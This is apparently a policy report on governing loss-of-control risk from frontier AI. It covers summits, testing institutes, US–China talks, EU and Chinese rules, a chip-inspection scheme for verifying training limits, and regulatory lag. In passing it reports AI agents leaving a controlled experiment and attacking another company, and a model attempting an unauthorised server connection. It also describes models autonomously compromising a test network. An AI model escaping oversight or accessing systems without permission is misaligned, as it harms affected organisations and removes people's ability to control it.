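| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the UK and the US but not China | Named models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission |
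| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the UK or the US | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the UK, the US and China | Nothing specific |

At Bletchley the governments agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. They also backed the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. The ministers in Seoul were more ambitious. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they agreed to work together on risk thresholds for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The promises companies made at Seoul were more demanding than anything the governments accepted.

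By 2025 governments had become more interested in growth and competition. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes this change at the June 2025 meeting of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. The G7 had drawn up a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but its leaders' 2025 statement was mainly about prosperity and getting businesses to adopt AI.

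The UK and the US refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could paralyse the technology. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, both countries signed the New Delhi summit's statement, which emphasised voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at that summit that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

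More countries signed the later texts partly because those texts committed them to less, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress on loss of control.

### Cooperation between testing institutes

The most practical result of the Seoul summit was a network of national testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The institutes have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get similar results. This is useful groundwork for any agreement, because two governments can't enforce a shared safety threshold if their testers measure it differently.

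In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The network has no power over companies or its members, and China is not a member.

Smaller partnerships can go further. The UK and Canada renewed theirs in October 2026. Their joint statement, republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, includes plans for compatible security standards and regular exchanges on new risks. The two governments could share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations on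 21 September.

These arrangements still depend on companies giving testers access to their models. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI. If the reports are right, even AISI, the best-funded institute in the network, can't be sure it will have anything to share.

### The US–China dialogue

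On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue". Neither quoted passage defined an incident or specified what each side would have to disclose.

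Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what would justify a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent accessing computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. By that standard, the July attack on Hugging Face might not have justified a message. American lawmakers have had the same disagreement about near misses.

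Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The US has no such federal rule for frontier developers, and California's covers very few events. The US government could therefore often tell China only what a company had volunteered.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, farming and Iran.

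Three statements on AI came out of it:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.
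- Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The military point builds on a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader, covering all major military action, but it concerns what commanders choose to delegate to a machine. It would do little about a model that escaped from a company's laboratory, because nobody would have chosen to delegate anything to it.

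Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, VOA reported. He may be right, but an incident channel is worth having even between rivals, because its main purpose is to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

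### Burnham's Manchester Compact

The G20, a group of the largest economies, includes the US, China and the EU. Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. He now wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would be based on the four safeguards he gave MPs: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The Prime Minister's Office says human control means people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

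Governments could fairly easily make openness and independent checks legal duties, because officials can tell whether a company filed a report or admitted an auditor. Human control matters most here but is the hardest to write into an agreement. AISI has found no reliable evidence that current techniques will keep much more capable systems under control, so a government that promised control might be promising something its scientists can't deliver. A workable agreement would have to specify what developers must do when they can't show that people could step in.

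AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. A Politico analysis, relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, describes a two-stage plan. Countries would first agree technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the US, China or both would probably resist it. Andrew Strait, who left AISI in August, said fully developed standards would take years.

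The Miami meeting is unlikely to settle much. enikos.gr reports that officials expect no separate session on AI, and Jonathan Black, a former British negotiator, expects the detailed talks to wait until 2027. Burnham has told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to agree them then. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed much more work. They were apparently drafted hurriedly over the weekend before Burnham presented them.

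The American position is the largest obstacle to international agreement. Before a G20 ministers' meeting in September, a White House official said the US would press members "not to set up new regulatory organizations" for AI (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). The G20 works by consensus and can't compel its members, but Stan (2026) argues in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that its agreed wording influences what national regulators feel entitled to do. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety.

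A deal may still be possible. The US objects mainly to new institutions, and the White House Accord already commits six American companies to internal controls and outside audits. A compact that asked every G20 country to seek similar controls from its own developers, without creating a new body, would be harder for Trump to reject. It would also have the Accord's weaknesses, including letting companies choose their own auditors and not requiring anyone to publish the findings.

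If the US refuses, ministers hope to assemble a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Countries such as Canada and France host few leading developers, but together they have customers that those developers would not want to lose. They could require the same safety evidence before allowing a model to be sold. This seems the most promising version of Burnham's idea because it doesn't depend on US consent.

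King Charles launched a separate initiative, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from six large technology companies present. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation, so they are closer to the company promises of 2023 than to the Compact.

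### The EU's binding rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

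The Act gives little detail, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. It requires them to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control more directly than any British or American law, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes deception, self-replication and AI systems that improve other AI systems.

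A company that signs the Code must say in advance what level of each risk it would accept, and must not proceed if a model exceeds it. It must usually bring in outside evaluators and send the Commission's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. As with the Seoul commitments, each company proposes its own limits, but under the Code the AI Office can challenge them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

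| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Incident that injures nobody | A serious cybersecurity breach counts | Counts only under the deception clause |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
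| Power to take a model off the market | Yes, within the EU | No |

The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. If OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack only on 21 July, when it announced the attack, its report would have been due by 26 July. The rules may not have covered these models, however, because the attack grew out of an internal test. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it probably does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own work in California. The Code's signatories promise to assess risks during development, but mainly for models they intend to sell in Europe. The EU's rules, like those everywhere else, are therefore weakest on recursive self-improvement.

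The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to influence a board's decisions. The Commission does not appear to have fined any frontier developer under these powers, but four months is a short time for a case against a large company, so it is too early to judge how strict the Commission will be. Europe's more visible action on AI has come under another law, the Digital Services Act, which Stan reports regulators are enforcing against ChatGPT and other platforms.

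Critics argue that rules like those in the EU's AI Act slow European companies and delay new products. These are real drawbacks, but the Act has not driven the leading American developers out of Europe. Its record weakens British ministers' claim that one jurisdiction can do little about foreign companies. A South Korean law in force since January 2026 also puts safety duties on developers of very large models.

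### China's rules

China has binding rules on AI but no general AI law. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can keep a product off the market, a stronger power than either the UK or the US has in law. But the assessment is mostly about politically forbidden content, and the rules do not cover models that are not offered to the public in China. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 mentions loss of control, but it is guidance and not binding. Operators of computer networks must also report major cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, and Beijing could share information from these reports through the new incident channel.

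### Could anyone verify a limit?

A treaty that capped how large or how fast training could be would need inspections, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead. Supporters think this is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, set out a detailed scheme in 2023 in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind model. It would work like this:

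1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. Software on each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the fingerprints match a permitted run, repeating small parts of the training to confirm it.

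Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for such a run. If inspectors examine 300 chips, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one of the 10,000 and catching the run. They would also have time to do so, because at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, the run would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations.

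The calculation fails if the 10,000 chips are not on the register, because inspectors can't pick a chip they don't know about. Millions of chips are already in use without the necessary software. China is building its own chips, according to Bessent, so Chinese manufacturers would also have to take part. Each side would have to trust that the software did not leak trade secrets and that the other side had not tampered with it.

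Like the threshold in the state laws, a cap on computation would become outdated as training methods improved. The scheme also measures training rather than use, so inspectors could confirm that a model stayed under the cap and still not know whether the company had used it to design the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be very hard to check this way, and checking it would probably require evaluators inside the laboratories of rival powers.

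Governments can reach some agreements before they solve all this. A country that hides an incident or skips a joint test gains much less than one that secretly trains a stronger model, so agreements on reporting and testing can work with weaker checks. The US and China could begin by defining which incidents each must report to the other, and could start building chip registers while the technology for deeper inspections improves.

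## How far policy lags behind the technology, and whether that is a failure

Laws on frontier AI have taken between one and just over four years to take effect after being proposed. In that time, the length of the tasks AI can do alone has grown at least threefold and probably much more. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger, and careful lawmaking takes some time. But a few of the missing rules would cost little and need no further research, so their delay is hard to defend.

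### How fast capabilities are growing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR both track progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the hardest tasks a model can usually finish alone. AISI uses hacking tasks. The blogger thomaster reports in *dont say i didnt warn you* that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this task length has fallen from eight months to 4.7 months. AISI has since said that recent models exceeded its earlier trends.

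Progress on software tasks looks faster still. According to thomaster, the UK's Government Office for Science reported that models could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and twelve hours in February 2026, succeeding roughly half the time. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time in January 2026 was 89 days. In May, AISI used METR's results to estimate just over four months at a stricter standard of 80% success. The best models have already reached 16 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

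The AI Security Institute published its newest result on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result had been a win against a small, weakly defended network.

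AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest cybersecurity test, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours, while the median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

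The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or human help could improve them. AISI had already warned in July that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

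### The lag in months and doublings

To compare this growth with the speed of lawmaking, divide the number of months a rule took by the doubling time, then raise 2 to that power. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, 12 months later. At AISI's newer rate:

- 12 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.55 doublings
- 2^2.55 ≈ 5.9

So if the best model could do a one-hour hacking task when Wiener introduced the bill, the best one could do about a six-hour task when the law took effect. The table shows the same calculation for three other rules, using both of AISI's doubling times.

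| Rule | Proposed | In force | Months | Growth if tasks double every 8 months | Growth if they double every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 times | 6 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 7 times | 26 times |
| The UK law promised in the King's Speech | July 2024 | No date | 29 so far | 12 times | 72 times |
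| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 83 times | About 1,800 times |

The last figure is not a serious estimate, because AISI only began testing in November 2023 and did not find the faster rate until 2026. The 8-month column is a better guide to the earlier years. The starting dates are also debatable. California's lag would fall to six months if counted from July 2025, when Wiener added SB 53's main disclosure duties, but rise to 23 months if counted from February 2024, when he introduced SB 1047, which was later vetoed. The EU's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations as the technology changed.

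Governments can move faster when they don't legislate. American officials began to consider checks on models in April 2026 and finished their testing framework by 3 August, which is less than one doubling period at AISI's newer rate. But without legislation the framework is voluntary, so any company can refuse to join.

The harm a model could do depends on what it has access to, how well its targets defend themselves, and whether it or its user tries to cause harm, so a model that can do tasks six times as long is not six times as dangerous. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but not for an attack that has to work the first time. Danger can also jump when a model gains one missing skill, even if the average length of the tasks it can do has barely changed.

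Some rules keep their value as models improve. A duty to report serious incidents is at least as useful after five doublings as before. For cyberattacks, the race between attackers and defenders may matter more than the one between policy and technology. In a letter of 17 November to Jay Clayton, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators warned that AI finds weaknesses faster than many organisations can respond, and that testing and installing a fix can take weeks or months. A frontier AI law would not shorten that delay.

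### Why compute thresholds go stale

Thresholds based on training computation are the clearest example of a rule that loses value over time. President Biden chose 10^26 operations in October 2023, and New York will apply the same number from January 2027, 38 months later. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates, a developer could match a 10^26 model from 2023 with about 1.9 × 10^25 operations by then. By spring 2028, it would need only about 10^25, which is the EU's threshold.

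The threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Models often do better on hard tasks when they have more time and computing power, which is why AISI worries about tests that allow little of either. If two companies trained equally large models, the one that spent more on running its model could get far more dangerous work out of it.

The opposite problem is that, as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer unusual. California and New York limit this by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The EU handles both problems better because the European Commission can change its threshold without a new Act and can designate a capable model that falls below it.

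### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham's change of tone in November followed a four-page letter of 29 November from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. According to Inc. Russia, the letter drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations.

De Zoete and Burnikell based their warning that AI could outpace human control on how much of the companies' own research AI now does. At Anthropic, AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of research work. At OpenAI in September, the work done by AI agents would have cost, at customer prices, about twice what the researchers were paid, excluding shares. They concluded that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted by The Straits Times, and that progress could speed up considerably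 as early as 2027.

They stressed that they could not tell when the acceleration would come or how large it would be. They were more definite that safety techniques already have "significant limitations". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports that they found no reliable evidence that these techniques would suffice for much more capable systems, and knew of no method that fully ensures a model acts as its developer intends. This does not prove that the techniques will fail, but engineers would not open a bridge without evidence that it would hold, and AI companies are already using models to build their successors.

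Official opinion has changed a lot in three years. In October 2023, government experts thought an existential threat would require AI to "outpace mitigations" and avoid being switched off (City AM's *No10*). The letter suggests that AI could now outpace mitigations. As of December 2025, no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, and early signs of autonomy appeared "only in controlled experiments" (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Seven months later, OpenAI's agents left a controlled experiment and attacked another company.

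The letter deserves more weight than a campaigner's warning because AISI has tested the models and does not sell them. Its main weaknesses as evidence are that it relies on companies' own figures and that AISI has no record of forecasting recursive self-improvement. AISI's cyber forecasts were too low this year, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but hacking tests are much easier to score than research.

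AISI plans next to publish draft voluntary standards on risk management, monitoring frontier models, and openness about automated research. These may not be enough because, as the letter explains, developers decide how much danger is acceptable and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that limit.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments have faced this kind of problem with earlier technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media is an example. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023.

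Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct rather than trying to predict every harm. This is harder with frontier AI than with most technologies, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If people lost control of an AI system, correcting the mistake might become impossible.

The UK set up AISI to address the first half of the dilemma. In 2023, the government argued that it could only develop effective rules if it understood the technology better, and it wanted the institute to make sure the country was "not caught off guard". Ministers now know much more because of the institute, although Zero Energy caught even AISI off guard. But AISI has no powers, so it does nothing about the second half of the dilemma, which is that ministers need a way to act quickly on a danger once they understand it.

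The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma" and mentions two ways to ease it. One is to prepare measures that start when new evidence of danger appears. The other is to make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. Lawmakers also have several standard tools for keeping a law up to date:

| Tool | How it works | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
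| Delegated powers | The legislature sets the aims, and ministers or an agency write the details | New York's new office can add reporting duties | Elected lawmakers have less control |
| Review date | Someone must reassess the law by a fixed date | California's annual recommendations on its definitions | The legislature can ignore the advice |
| Sunset clause | The law expires unless lawmakers renew it | The audit rules and freeze in the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan | Useful rules may lapse in a political fight |
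| Trigger | A duty begins when a model reaches a set capability | The proposals in *Science* | Someone has to notice in time |

Delegated powers, which let ministers or agencies make rules under an existing law, save the most time. British ministers can often make regulations this way in a few months, but MPs can normally only accept or reject them, not amend them. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore have to spell out what an AI agency could change, or companies would challenge each update in court.

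These tools help only once a legislature has passed the first law. The UK has no frontier AI Act to update, so its ministers would first have to get one through Parliament, which is the slowest step.

### Do governments defer to the industry?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, says AI companies lobby governments to stall regulation by claiming it would crush innovation. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, thinks governments are far behind the companies. A good deal of evidence supports them. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, and President Trump's testing order gave officials 30 days with a model instead of 90 after industry leaders objected.

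The British government has also been gentle. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in Parliament about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Prime Minister Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safe (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that the UK "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making openness a condition of operating there.

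The best reply is that AI companies want different things. Anthropic has asked for binding rules, while Meta has spent heavily to prevent stricter state rules. Governments have also been willing to hurt AI companies, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic's models offline in June. And delay can have more ordinary causes. The supporter of a superintelligence ban who complained in LabourList about the missing British bill blamed "competing priorities" rather than lobbying.

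Officials are better described as dependent on the companies than as deferential to them. They need access to the companies' models for testing and to their logs for investigating incidents, so they have reason to avoid a quarrel. A legal right of access would make them less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority (WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*), and many Republicans see safety rules as a handicap. The doubling times for task length give a rough idea of how large that handicap would be. If the length of the tasks the best model can do doubles every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, a 30-day delay is 0.21 of a doubling and would make those tasks about 14% shorter than they would otherwise be. A 90-day delay is 0.63 of a doubling and would make them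 about 35% shorter.

Those figures hold only if all progress stops during the delay. Progress would usually continue during a testing period, because developers can work on the next model while officials examine the last one. Disclosure and incident reporting need not delay development. The objection is therefore weak against most of the rules that experts widely support, but much stronger against a long pause, a slow licensing system or a 90-day wait for every new generation of models.

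Supporters of Trump's position can reply that small rules accumulate, that regulators rarely give up powers, and that it matters which country leads in AI. The senators who wrote to Clayton cited a test in which Qwen, a Chinese model, tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation, though the researchers had not established malicious intent. That result is a reason to want trustworthy American models and to want outsiders to test all models, including American ones.

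### Is existing law enough?

In December 2025, the British technology department said AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology, City AM reported. Trump and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, have promised to enforce existing laws strictly, according to Baker Botts. Clayton's task force is considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

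General laws age well, which is a big advantage. What counts as reasonable care in a negligence case changes with the technology, so legislators don't have to update a threshold. When an AI product injures a customer, these laws may be adequate, or need only small changes.

Existing laws are much less useful for preventing loss of control. If a model escapes from a laboratory without harming anyone, there may be no victim to bring a case and no regulator with a duty to investigate. Ministers can fairly say that these laws cover many uses of AI, but not that they cover the development of frontier models.

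### Do safety rules protect large firms?

Ferguson's fear that safety rules could give large companies an anti-competitive "moat" has a basis, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company whatever its size. If a set of rules costs $5 million a year to follow, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

The $500 million threshold in the state laws protects start-ups from most of the cost of compliance, which would fall mainly on a few medium-sized developers. For them, the price of chips and data centres is already a much bigger barrier. Meta and OpenAI's president also paid to fight state regulation, which they probably would not have done if safety rules mainly benefited the largest firms.

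Ferguson's worry is more convincing for audits and licences, where a large company could help write the standards and then hire most of the qualified people. It is a good reason to keep the thresholds high, publish the standards and stop incumbents from controlling them, but it isn't a reason to let companies keep serious incidents secret.

### Does loss of control crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, objected to the pause letter in 2023. They argued that it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. Kyle gave such critics some evidence when he put bias and discrimination outside AISI's remit. Governments have limited money and expert staff, so one that hires a specialist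 in rogue agents may not hire a specialist in unfair benefit decisions.

Warnings about catastrophic risks from AI don't seem to distract the public from its immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about catastrophic risks did not make people less worried about immediate harms. People were more worried about the immediate harms than the catastrophic risks. The experiments measured opinion, so they do not show how ministers divide their time.

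Little in British policy suggests that loss of control has crowded out other concerns. A dispute over copyright, a present-day issue, helped to delay the frontier AI bill, and the human rights committee's report covered both discrimination and superintelligence. Some measures address present harms as well as loss of control, since an auditor with access to a company's records could look for both bias and dangerous behaviour. The critics have a stronger case for a fair share of the budget than for treating loss of control as a distraction.

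### Is the evidence too weak, or will it come too late?

The Reason Foundation wants rules to follow demonstrated risks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help whether or not the worst forecasts are right. The British government took a similar line in the Lords on 3 February 2026, when a peer cited a finding that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated and asked for an expert group on superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that it was taking a "proactive, evidence-led approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Relying on evidence is sensible, because rules based on bad guesses can waste money, block useful products and make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

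Stuart Russell says safeguards may take "time that we may not have" (The Independent). Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, similarly complained of Burnham that "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". Kyle acknowledged in *Letter AI Security Institute* in 2025 that the full extent of the risks was unknown but that the country must not ignore them. Ministers have therefore known for some time that they might have to act without proof.

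The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says much less is known about how far this automation would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. It still favours some preparation, partly because public anger could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centres. November's votes to restrict data centres show that political action can come before better evidence.

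The two sides are easier to reconcile if the evidence required depends on how burdensome the measure is. A government would need very little evidence to require a report that takes a company a day to write, but a lot to stop a billion-dollar project. By that standard, some parts of the lag are failures and others are not.

The UK has failed by not requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety plans or report serious incidents. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, and ministers have had California's law to copy since September 2025. Congress has failed in the same way, but the consequences are smaller because state laws already cover most leading American developers.

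The lack of a licensing system is easier to excuse, since nobody has a reliable test for deciding who should get a licence. The delay in requiring audits is partly excusable. Starting them in 2028 is reasonable while auditors have so few standards to measure against, but both governments could have paid to develop those standards sooner.

The power to halt a model is a harder case, because officials would need strong evidence to use it and might abuse it. But writing the law requires much less evidence than issuing an order under it, and drafting takes time. If AISI told ministers tomorrow that a model was escaping its developer's control, it would be too late to start drafting the law.
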